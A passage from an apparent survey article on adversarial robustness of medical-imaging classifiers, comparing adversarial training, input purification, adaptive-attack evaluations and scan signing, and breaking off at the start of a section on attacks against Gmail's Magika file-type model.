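$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] < 0.$$

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' synthetic dataset fit this description. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks tend to learn the same fragile patterns, which would explain why transfer attacks work.

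A non-robust feature can be medically meaningful, such as a faint texture caused by disease, or it can be a quirk of one hospital's scanner. Whether a feature counts as non-robust also depends on the attack budget, because a pattern that an attacker can reverse with a change of 4/255 may survive a change of 1/255.

### How the experiment isolates fragile features

Mouton and colleagues used a method that Ilyas and colleagues had devised for photographs:

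1. Train a network on the real images with their correct labels.
2. Take each training image that the network classifies correctly and pick a target class at random.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to alter the image, by at most 4/255 per pixel, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these altered images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

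For example, an X-ray of a child with pneumonia is altered slightly so that the first network classifies it as healthy, and is then labeled "healthy". To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary X-rays with the wrong labels. If the second network, trained on this set, still diagnoses real X-rays correctly, it must have learned from the tiny alterations, because nothing else in the images matches the labels.

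One objection is that the alterations might add visible information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured this effect and found that it exists but is small. They also ran a stricter version of the experiment, in which every image of a given class gets the same wrong target, so the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% in the stricter version, compared with 10% for guessing. Two of the medical tasks have only two classes, so if the target always differs from the true class, the experiment is automatically the stricter version.

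### Results on five MedMNIST datasets

*MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) presents a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels for quick comparisons of machine-learning methods. Mouton and colleagues used 32-pixel versions of five of its datasets and trained a WideResNet from scratch on each. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that a common class can't dominate the score.

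The networks trained only on fragile features did far better than chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, which has nine types of colon tissue, balanced accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, balanced accuracy was 81.62%, only 2 percentage points below the hardened network.

The PathMNIST test images came from a different clinical centre than the training images, so the fragile features are unlikely to be just artifacts of one hospital's equipment.

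Mouton and colleagues tested how well networks do without these features by adversarially training the same architecture with TRADES, using a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a robustness weight of 5.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Standard, clean | Hardened, clean | Clean cost, points | Hardened, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colon tissue, 9 types | 89,996 | 88.55% | 76.08% | 12.5 | 57.45% |
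| OctMNIST | Retinal scans, 4 diagnoses | 97,477 | 82.90% | 72.60% | 10.3 | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT, 11 organs | 13,940 | Graph only | 73.71% | 2 to 12 | 67.88% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Children's chest X-rays, 2 classes | 4,708 | Graph only | 83.68% | 2 to 12 | 73.85% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound, 2 classes | 546 | Graph only | 74.75% | 2 to 12 | 64.79% |

For the last three datasets, the article shows the standard networks' scores only in a plot, and gives only the overall range of the drops in score. Scores fell by more than 10 points on both PathMNIST and OctMNIST, so the smallest drop, about 2 points, must have been on one of the three smaller datasets. The BreastMNIST figures are the least certain because its test set has only 156 images.

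Hardening gave substantial protection against AutoAttack, which reduced the standard networks' accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. Raising the training budget to 8/255 lowered the hardened networks' clean accuracy slightly further.

These results show that fragile features help with diagnosis, but the drop in clean accuracy may overstate how much, because the hardened networks may also have failed to learn some sturdy features. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset where standard training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. So the drop in accuracy may be avoidable even though fragile features are useful.

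Researchers also dispute how much non-robust features explain in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues showed these features to be useful only in supervised classification, where a model trains on labelled images. This objection matters little here because all five medical tasks are supervised classification. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no predictive features and instead exploit blind spots of one particular network. If so, a model that ignored every fragile feature could still be open to attack.

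### When image conditions change

Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images with simulated faults from the *MedMNIST-C* benchmark (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024). The benchmark applies faults typical of each kind of image at five levels of severity. For example, it adds air bubbles, stain deposits and blur to pathology images, and it adds speckle noise to retinal scans and reduces their contrast.

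| Dataset | Standard, clean | Standard, faulty images | Hardened, clean | Hardened, faulty images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 24.89% | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 27.72% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

On OctMNIST, the standard network scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The hardened networks did better on faulty images from every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. By these figures, the hardened network would be more accurate overall if more than about 24% of retinal scans, or 37% of pathology images, were as faulty as those in the benchmark, but a well-run clinic should have far fewer faulty images than that.

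There may be simpler ways to get the same benefit. Di Salvo and colleagues added simulated faults to the training images of a ResNet-18, without adversarial training. Its average AUROC on faulty images across 12 datasets rose from 0.841 to 0.933. On categories of fault left out of training, the gain was 0.040. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try adding simulated faults, and that doing so could shrink the hardened networks' advantage.

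The standard networks in the MedMNIST study may also have been unusually fragile. Di Salvo and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on larger images, 224 pixels wide. Averaged over the 12 datasets, a ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on faulty ones, while a vision transformer's fell only from 78.9% to 72.0%. Those averages cover different datasets, but both drops are much smaller than the 64 points that the standard network lost on PathMNIST.

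Real changes between hospitals may not resemble simulated faults. The clean PathMNIST test images come from a different clinical centre than the training images, though Mouton and colleagues treat both sets as coming from the same source. On these test images, the standard network was 12.5 points more accurate than the hardened one.

### The experiments of Dong and colleagues

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with several versions of adversarial training. They used a training budget of 8/255 on their eye photographs and on ISIC, a set of 2,750 skin lesion images. The table shows the results for plain adversarial training. The binary eye task described earlier lost 12.5 points.

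| Task | Standard, clean | Hardened, clean | Standard, AutoAttack at 8/255 | Hardened, AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, 4 grades | 50.0% | 46.7% | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| Skin lesions, 2 classes | 64.9% | 61.2% | 1.6% | 34.8% |
| Skin lesions, 3 classes | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.1% | 20.9% |

Every row shows a loss in clean accuracy. The one exception on these datasets is a variant called HAT, which raised clean accuracy on the two-class skin task to 68.6%, but was less robust than plain adversarial training, with 22.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

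The hopeful conclusion depends mainly on results from chest X-rays. Dong and colleagues took 10,000 images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection covering 14 diseases, and trained on 8,000 of them. They compared two training budgets only on this task.

| Chest X-ray model | Clean AUROC | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
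| Hardened at 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.517 | 0.304 |
| Hardened at 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.531 | 0.355 |

The smaller budget gave the best clean score and nearly as much protection against small attacks as the larger one. A second method, designed for medical images, showed the same pattern, with a clean AUROC of 0.723 at 4/255 and 0.702 at 8/255. Dong and colleagues suggest that X-rays share so much anatomy that slightly altered copies act as extra training images.

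If that is right, the gain is partly due to a shortage of ordinary images. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 on 78,468 X-rays from the same collection and reached an AUROC of 0.768, even though the images were only 28 pixels wide. The test images differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more X-rays would help at least as much as adversarial training.

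### Segmentation

A segmentation model outlines a structure, such as a lung or a skin lesion, by labelling every pixel. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the model's region $A$ with the correct region $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Dong and colleagues trained U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on images of skin lesions and on chest X-rays from a COVID-19 database. They attacked it with PGD designed to lower the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap.

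| Images | Standard, clean | Hardened, clean | Standard, PGD at 8/255 | Hardened, PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.140 | 0.694 |
| Lungs | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.246 | 0.860 |

Hardening reduced clean performance by 0.016 and 0.007, a small loss for this much protection, although a stronger attack might have done more damage. The extra computing was a bigger drawback, since each round of training took about 11 times as long.

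*Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes a way to avoid even this loss. During training, the method adds small random noise inside the network to steer it away from noise-sensitive details. On CT and ultrasound images, this improved Dice scores on clean images and reduced the damage from PGD attacks. Adding adversarial training made the network more robust without lowering clean accuracy.

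### Adversarial training with data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on modified copies of the images, for instance with higher contrast. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* combines it with adversarial training in a method called RTDA, which minimises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \text{JSD}\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{aug}}),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

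The first term is the ordinary loss on the attacked image. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's predictions differ across the clean image, the augmented copy $x_{\text{aug}}$ and the attacked image.

The researchers tested RTDA on three tasks and reported most of the results as graphs. On 6,432 chest X-rays, neither RTDA nor plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under strong attacks. On 9,173 mammograms, RTDA kept its clean accuracy and was the most robust method at most attack strengths. On 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos, both methods lost some clean accuracy.

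RTDA was also more robust to changes in contrast than plain adversarial training, but its training had included such changes. The X-ray and ultrasound models given only adversarial training remained sensitive to them. Adversarial training alone evidently doesn't protect against every change in image conditions, which limits the MedMNIST finding on faulty images.

The training budgets were 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound. They are probably $\ell_2$ budgets, which limit the total change to an image. Spread evenly over a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, they would allow changes of about 2.3, 0.04 and 0.3 brightness steps per pixel, but an attacker could concentrate the change in fewer pixels. The mammogram budget is so small that it isn't surprising that clean accuracy didn't change. The standard mammogram model was also hard to fool, staying above 50%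 accuracy up to an attack budget of 5. The researchers suspect that the images' high resolution makes attacks harder to find. If so, their 20-step PGD may have missed some.

### What explains the disagreement?

Training with a smaller perturbation budget reduces the loss in clean performance. Mouton and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both got better clean scores at 4/255 than at 8/255. But at 4/255, the score on PathMNIST fell 12.5 points while the chest X-ray model improved, so the budget can't be the whole explanation. In the RTDA study, ultrasound was the only task to lose accuracy, even though it had a smaller budget per pixel than X-rays.

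Training set size also seems to matter, though not consistently. The two largest MedMNIST datasets lost more than 10 points each, the smallest loss was on a smaller dataset, and the chest X-ray model, trained on only 8,000 images, improved. This fits what Tsipras and colleagues saw with digits, where adversarial examples helped when ordinary ones were scarce. But the two-class model for eye photographs had only 960 training images and still lost 12.5 points.

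The skin lesion images give the clearest evidence that the task matters. With the same collection and training budget, hardening lowered accuracy by 8 points when the model had to name the type of lesion, but lowered the Dice score by only 0.016 when it had to outline the lesion. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is plausible because a lesion's outline is large and visible, whereas its type may depend on fine texture that a small change can disturb. The choice between accuracy and AUROC probably doesn't explain the wider disagreement, because Mouton and colleagues found the same trends with both.

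It is unclear whether the accuracy losses on MedMNIST would carry over to full-size scans, because none of these studies hardened the same network on the same scans at several resolutions. RTDA lost no accuracy on mammograms 1,024 pixels wide, but its tiny perturbation budget could explain that. Yang and colleagues warn against using their MedMNIST collection for clinical purposes, because shrinking an image can remove the signs of disease.

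## Cleaning a medical image before the model reads it

Adversarial training changes the model, and it lowered clean accuracy on most of the small biomedical datasets. Input preprocessing changes the image instead. Engineers use related methods on files, such as preprocessing with a secret key and reducing the precision of a program's bytes. In medicine, preprocessing can also lower clean accuracy, and many filters with high robustness scores failed once an attacker took them into account.

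### What each method removes

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and heavily rounds the values for the fine patterns. This discards much of an attacker's pixel noise, but it can also remove faint tissue texture, which consists of fine patterns too.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose the neighbourhood is three pixels by three, and a mammogram shows a calcium deposit as a bright square two pixels wide. No neighbourhood contains more than four bright pixels out of nine, so the middle value is always dark and the filter erases the deposit.

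Another method adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and uses the most common result. The noise masks the attacker's pattern. But in most copies it may also hide a nodule only slightly brighter than the surrounding lung, and the method will then classify the image as healthy.

Diffusion purification adds noise once and uses a generative model to rebuild the image. The model fills in whatever is typical of the images it trained on. If most of them showed healthy patients, it may replace a rare lesion with normal tissue.

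Cleaning methods designed for photographs can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on unaltered scans. In *MedRDF*, Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) tested two of them on chest X-rays, using a ResNet-18 that classified 94.4% of unaltered images correctly. Random resizing and padding lowered that accuracy to 66.2%, and ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images, lowered it to 88.3%.

### MedRDF: noise, filtering and a vote

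Xu and colleagues wanted a gentler method that needs no retraining. MedRDF works as follows:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the scan and add random noise to each.
2. Reduce the noise in each copy with a simple filter, such as a median filter.
3. Classify every copy with the hospital's existing model.
4. Return the most common answer, or no answer if the vote is too close.

If $h$ is the existing model, $D$ the filter and $\eta$ the random noise, the result is

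$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; \mathbb{P}\big(h(D(x+\eta)) = k\big).$$

The method assumes that an adversarial example lies in a small region of inputs that the model misclassifies, so that most noisy copies of it fall outside that region. It resembles randomised smoothing but provides no certificate of robustness. The statistical test in step 4 guards only against an unlucky draw of noise.

The researchers tested MedRDF on two public datasets. One has 3,886 chest X-rays showing COVID-19, viral pneumonia or neither. The other, DermaMNIST, has 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes, shrunk to 28 pixels wide. The table shows results under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 for a median filter with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

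| Images and model | Clean, no defence | Clean, MedRDF | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, MedRDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| X-rays, AG-Sononet-16 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 74.1% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 68.7% | 0.9% | 66.4% |
| Skin, AG-Sononet-16 | 70.6% | 68.3% | 0.1% | 68.2% |

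Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 6 points. The type of noise affects the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. With Gaussian noise, the ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 points on clean X-rays, but its accuracy under attack was 78.2% instead of 89.6%. The amount of noise matters even more. On clean X-rays, the ResNet-50 scored 91.6% at the chosen noise level of 0.1, 77.4% at 0.15 and 50.0% at 0.2.

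Classifying 10,000 copies took 3.8 seconds per X-ray. With 100 copies it took 0.1 seconds, and accuracy was about the same.

MedRDF also reports how clearly the vote was won. With $K$ possible diagnoses, $n$ copies, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ votes for the two leading answers, the score is

$$RM = \frac{K\,(n_A - n_B)}{n}.$$

For the X-rays, Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor recheck any scan with a score below 1. This rule is useful even without an attack, since on unaltered X-rays with the ResNet-50 it would send 7.8% of scans to a doctor and catch about five in six of the model's mistakes.

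The robustness scores are much less convincing. Xu and colleagues computed their attacks against the undefended model and then gave the altered images to MedRDF, so they did not adapt the attacks to its noise, filter or vote. The results also suggest that the test was weak, because on X-rays with AG-Sononet-16, MedRDF scored higher under attack than on clean images.

Accuracy also sometimes rose as the attacker's budget grew. At a noise level of 0.15, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.4% on clean X-rays to 89.4% at a budget of 16/255. A larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, so a true worst-case attack can never do less damage when its budget increases.

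The comparison with adversarial training also mixes results from two filters. For X-rays and ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues pair the median filter's accuracy under attack with a clean accuracy of 95.6% from a different filter. The median filter's clean accuracy was 91.2%, which puts MedRDF below two of the three retrained models on clean images (95.2% and 94.0%) instead of above all three.

### Adversarial training and a hybrid defence

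Gerhart and Iyangar (October 2025) reported in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* that adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 12%, while a hybrid that added JPEG compression, median filtering and feature denoising lowered it by 3%. They used ResNet-50 and five classes from the ISIC 2020 collection of more than 33,000 skin images.

According to the paper, the hybrid "preserved 89% of the model's original clean accuracy", which would be a loss of 11%, but the same sentence gives the loss as 3%. The two figures agree if the hybrid's accuracy was 89% and the original model's was 92%. In that case, accuracy with adversarial training alone would have been about 80%.

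The robustness figures use different measures. Adversarial training cut the attack success rate by 58%, while the hybrid blocked 72% of adversarial inputs. If attacks on the undefended model succeeded 90% of the time, a 58% cut would leave a success rate of about 38%, compared with 28% for the hybrid. Neither figure can be converted into robust accuracy without the real starting rate.

It is also unclear which attacks the defences were tested against. The methods section describes only Nightshade, which alters training images so that a model learns the wrong associations, whereas an adversarial example targets a trained model. The results mention PGD and a one-step attack but give no perturbation budget. Gerhart and Iyangar describe their attacks as mainly white-box, but they report no attack designed to get around the compression and filtering.

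The hybrid's higher clean accuracy is surprising, since filtering removes information. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put a modern compression method in front of 11 hardened models from RobustBench, and it made all of them less accurate. The skin-image result might still be real, but it needs a repeat that states the budget, reports ordinary robust accuracy and uses an adaptive attack.

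### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. For purification, the defender first mixes the input $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon.$$

As the noise setting $t$ rises from 0 to 1, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0, so less of the original image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier classifies the result. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attacker's changes but weak enough to preserve the image's content.

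*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for DiffPure, the best-known version of this method, at three noise settings, using a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs.

| Noise setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 7.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.1 points of clean accuracy, which is a good trade. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 loses 11 points of clean accuracy and almost 7 points of robust accuracy. Too much noise harms both because even an attacked image must keep enough content for the classifier to recognise it. The diffusion model can then rebuild a realistic image of the wrong class, a failure that *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls purification error.

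Pei and colleagues give the attack budget as 8/255, but 4/255 is more likely. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) repeats the figures, apparently at 4/255. Two adversarially trained networks in the same table also have exactly the scores that Räber and colleagues list at 4/255.

The purification setting that works best for photographs may be wrong for scans, because a diagnosis may depend on texture, while a dog is still recognisable after its fur has changed. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much purification changes unaltered ImageNet photographs. DiffPure's average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of similarity to the original, was 25.5 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 13 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, which is more than most attackers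 in these studies are allowed to make.

Chen and Lu warn that clean accuracy can hide such changes, because developers choose the noise setting that keeps clean accuracy high on familiar images. They also argue that a diffusion model pulls unfamiliar images towards its training data. In a hospital, these images might come from a new scanner or show a rare disease.

Newer methods vary the noise within each image. Pei and colleagues add more noise to the regions that most influence the classifier, and report ImageNet accuracy of 74.5% on clean images and 60.1% on attacked ones. But on a scan, the most influential region may be the lesion, which would then get the strongest noise. *MANI-Pure* (2025) instead adds more noise to faint, fine detail, and comes within 0.59% of the original classifier's clean accuracy on photographs. This could also be the wrong place to add noise if a diagnosis depends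 on fine texture.

Medical researchers have started to test purification. *Secure yet fragile* studies models that several hospitals train together without sharing scans, and applies purification to the models' internal features rather than to the pixels. The defence helped most on images of abdominal organs and least on TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images whose classes depend on fine cellular detail. This fits the worry that purification removes useful texture, although the organ and tissue tasks also differ in other ways.

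Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, clean images with a network trained to produce realistic pictures. They report favourable results on several datasets under standard attacks, which is a weaker finding than resistance to attacks designed to defeat the purifier.

### Gradient masking and adaptive tests

A defence can hide the gradients that PGD follows without removing any adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, rounding hides the gradients because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Randomness hides them because a gradient from one run may be misleading on the next. PGD then fails to find the adversarial examples, but a better search may find them.

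In an adaptive test, evaluators run the real defence but calculate gradients through a smooth approximation of it, as they did for MeanSparse. If the defence is random, they average the gradients over many runs. Räber and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on image compression, using ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255.

| Compression method | Clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of the defence | Gradients taken through the defence | Strongest adaptive attack |
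|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior (neural network) | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| CRDR (neural network, realistic setting) | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 34.5% |

JPEG seems to protect well until the attacker takes it into account. With Hyperprior, an ordinary white-box attack appears to do no damage, yet an attacker who doesn't know about the defence does more, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Räber and colleagues confirmed the masking by replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers. The attack worked no worse, so the real gradients had contained no useful information for it.

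CRDR kept some real robustness. It rebuilds discarded detail as realistic texture, and Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes it harder to attack. But on a smaller set of images, its robust accuracy fell from 36.1% with 10 attack steps to 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400. Its clean accuracy was also only about 62%. It rarely matters if a network invents the texture of leaves in a photograph, but inventing healthy-looking tissue in a medical image could hide a disease.

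Diffusion purification has lost some of its reported robustness in the same way. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recalls that DiffPure originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pei and colleagues list 56.8% under a version of PGD with 200 steps that averages over random runs. The choice of test can even decide which kind of defence comes out ahead. These are their figures for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

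| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD averaged over random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.5% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| Method of Pei and colleagues | 93.2% | 80.5% | 59.4% |

The newest purifier beats this adversarially trained network by 17 points under AutoAttack but is 6.5 points behind under the other attack, a long one that averages over the purifier's randomness. Although AutoAttack is normally the harder test, its version for random defences was the weaker attack here. Evaluators therefore need to run both tests on a purifier, and its robust accuracy is at most the lower of the two scores.

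Purifiers are also slow to test, because an attack has to run the diffusion model many times. Räber and colleagues needed more than an hour to process 100 images with one diffusion defence. Evaluators often shorten their attacks to save time. Pei and colleagues used only 20 steps on ImageNet, so their robust scores there may be too high. Purification itself is getting faster. Nguyen and colleagues' method takes about one second per image, compared with 47 seconds for a leading earlier method. It reaches 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, which they call a record. Pei and colleagues' 60.1% comes from a different attack, so the two scores aren't comparable.

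### Five medical defences against an informed attacker

Yisroel Mirsky's group at Ben-Gurion University tested whether published medical defences still work against an attacker who knows about them. Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026) conclude in a book chapter, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, that such an attacker can evade five advanced defences and still fool the diagnostic model. The detailed results are in an earlier preprint of the work, *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022).

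The researchers rebuilt each defence and ran the attack from the original paper. They then ran an attack that took the defence into account, within the same limit on changes to the image. The table shows accuracy with the defence switched on.

| Defence | Scans | Clean | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual internal features | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
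| Several networks averaged together | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser built into the network | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist noise | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training with a detector | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training with a detector | Retinal scans | 99.0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The denoiser is the closest of the five to purification. Its developers had claimed protection only against attackers without full knowledge of the model, so Levy and colleagues designed their attack on their own networks with the same defence and transferred it to the model. This reduced accuracy to 3%, so keeping the model's parameters secret would not have protected it.

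Even against the original attack, the extra layers lowered the network's score on attacked chest X-rays from 62.3% to 50.0%.

Levy and colleagues couldn't reproduce good clean accuracy with two of the original designs, so they substituted standard ResNets, which limits what the study proves. Their conclusion that the leading medical defences provide no security at all is also too broad, because none of the five was plain adversarial training against PGD. The networks that Mouton and colleagues hardened this way kept much of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

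### Detecting altered scans

A detector can reduce the harm that purification does to clean images. *MedFedPure* (2025), a defence tested on brain MRI, uses one network to flag suspicious scans and a diffusion model to clean only those, so most genuine scans go straight to the classifier.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags a share $q$ of clean scans, and those scans are typical of the rest. Clean accuracy is then

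$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{original}} + q\,A_{\text{purified}}.$$

In the strongest setting of the diffusion sweep, purification lowers the classifier's clean accuracy from 76.5% to 61.7%. If the purifier runs only on images the detector flags, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, overall clean accuracy is 75.8%, a loss of less than one point instead of nearly 15.

The protection then depends on the detector, since an attacked scan that it misses never reaches the purifier. Levy and colleagues' first detector had an AUROC of 0.969 for telling altered X-rays from genuine ones under the original attack. Under the adaptive attack its AUROC was 0, which means that it rated every altered scan as less suspicious than every genuine one.

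### Securing the archive and signing the scans

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals prevent attackers from altering scans. A malware author creates the file that a detector reads, but a patient's scan normally comes from the hospital's own machine. It then travels through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the network that stores scans and delivers them to doctors and software. An outsider has to break into this system to change a scan, and hospitals can make that harder by encrypting network traffic and installing updates regularly.

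These measures don't change the image, so they don't lower clean accuracy, but they can't guarantee that every attacker is kept out. Levy and colleagues call a PACS a closed system, but they also cite reports that about a billion medical images were exposed online in 2020 and describe ways into the network through the internet, Wi-Fi and physical access.

A digital signature lets the receiving software detect a change even after a break-in. It works in three steps:

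1. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. The scanner uses a private key, which only it holds, to turn the hash into a signature, and attaches this to the file.
3. Before analysing the scan, the diagnostic software uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the image.

Without the private key, an attacker can't make a valid signature for an altered image. Changing a single pixel by one brightness step makes the check fail, so an invisible attack is as easy to detect as a crude one. Knowing how the diagnostic model works doesn't help the attacker. DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them.

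A signature proves only that the data have not changed since they were signed with a particular key. It can't reveal earlier changes, such as those made by malware on the scanner. It also fails if the attacker steals the key or alters the image inside the diagnostic software after the check. An attacker might also swap in another patient's genuine scan, so the signature should cover the patient's details as well as the pixels.

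Insiders remain a problem, since many of the attackers that Finlayson and colleagues describe work for the clinic that produces the image. If the clinic controls the signing key, it can sign an altered scan, which will then pass the insurer's check. Locking the key inside the scanner would make this fraud harder.

Legitimate changes, such as compressing a scan or removing the patient's name, also break a signature that covers the altered data, so hospitals need a trusted system to check the original and sign the new version. The diagnostic software must refuse unsigned scans or send them to a person, because otherwise an attacker could delete the signature. Scans from older machines that can't sign them would need the same treatment.

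## File identification in Gmail: adversarial training compared with secret preprocessing

A hospital can have its scanner sign each image, but signatures don't help an email provider, because the attacker both makes and sends the malicious file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to protect the model that identifies file types in Gmail. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files too much, so they worked with Google engineers to deploy a defence that scrambles the model's input with a secret key.

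### How Magika routes attachments

The model, Magika, is open source. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version. This version takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and a small neural network estimates the probability of each of 113 file types. If no type is likely enough, Magika gives a generic answer such as "unknown". In bulk use, it takes about 5.8 milliseconds per file on one ordinary processor.

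Older tools compare files with handwritten rules, and an extra space in a script can make a rule fail. The best of them averaged an F1-score of 88% on the file types it supported, compared with 99% for Magika on all 113 types. The gap was widest for text files. On PowerShell scripts, for example, the standard Unix tool scored 1% and Magika scored 99%.

Gmail needs to know the file type because its best malware scanners are specialised and too slow to run on every attachment. According to Nasr and colleagues, Gmail first runs a fast check for signs of known malware. It then uses Magika and some simpler type detectors to choose a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs, which examines the file. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that, because of Magika, the scanners for Microsoft Office documents receive several million files a day that they would otherwise have missed.

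### One weak component

Nasr and colleagues could make the public version of Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases by changing only 13 bytes of it. Gmail was using the same parameters at the time.

An attacker who can do this doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, because the malicious PDF goes to a scanner built for something else. Let $m$ be the share of malicious files that the attacker manages to misroute, $s$ the share that the right scanner catches, and $w$ the share that the wrong one catches. The system then catches

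$$(1-m)\,s + m\,w.$$

Suppose, using invented detection rates, that the right scanner catches 95% of malicious files and the wrong one 10%. If the attacker misroutes 90% of these files, the system catches 18.5% of them. Improving the right scanner to 99% raises this only to 18.9%, while cutting misrouting to 20% instead raises it to 78%. Improving the scanners therefore helps little while the router is easy to fool.

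Gmail has other protections, including rules based on file names. With Google's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF past all of them to an account they controlled. This proves a complete attack was possible, but one file can't show how often it would work. The success rates in the rest of the study are for Magika alone.

When Fratantonio and colleagues published Magika, they warned that attackers could use the public model to search for changes to a file that would mislead it. Gmail adopted Magika anyway because it was more accurate on many file types, and came to rely on it for those types.

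### Making Gmail's model different from the public one

The obvious first step is to stop using the public parameters, which leaves attackers with transfer attacks from substitute models. Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker, who knows the architecture, the training code and the defence and has similar training data, but doesn't know the private model's parameters or secret settings. They tested four ways to make the private model different:

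- **Another seed.** Google retrains the same network from a different random starting point.
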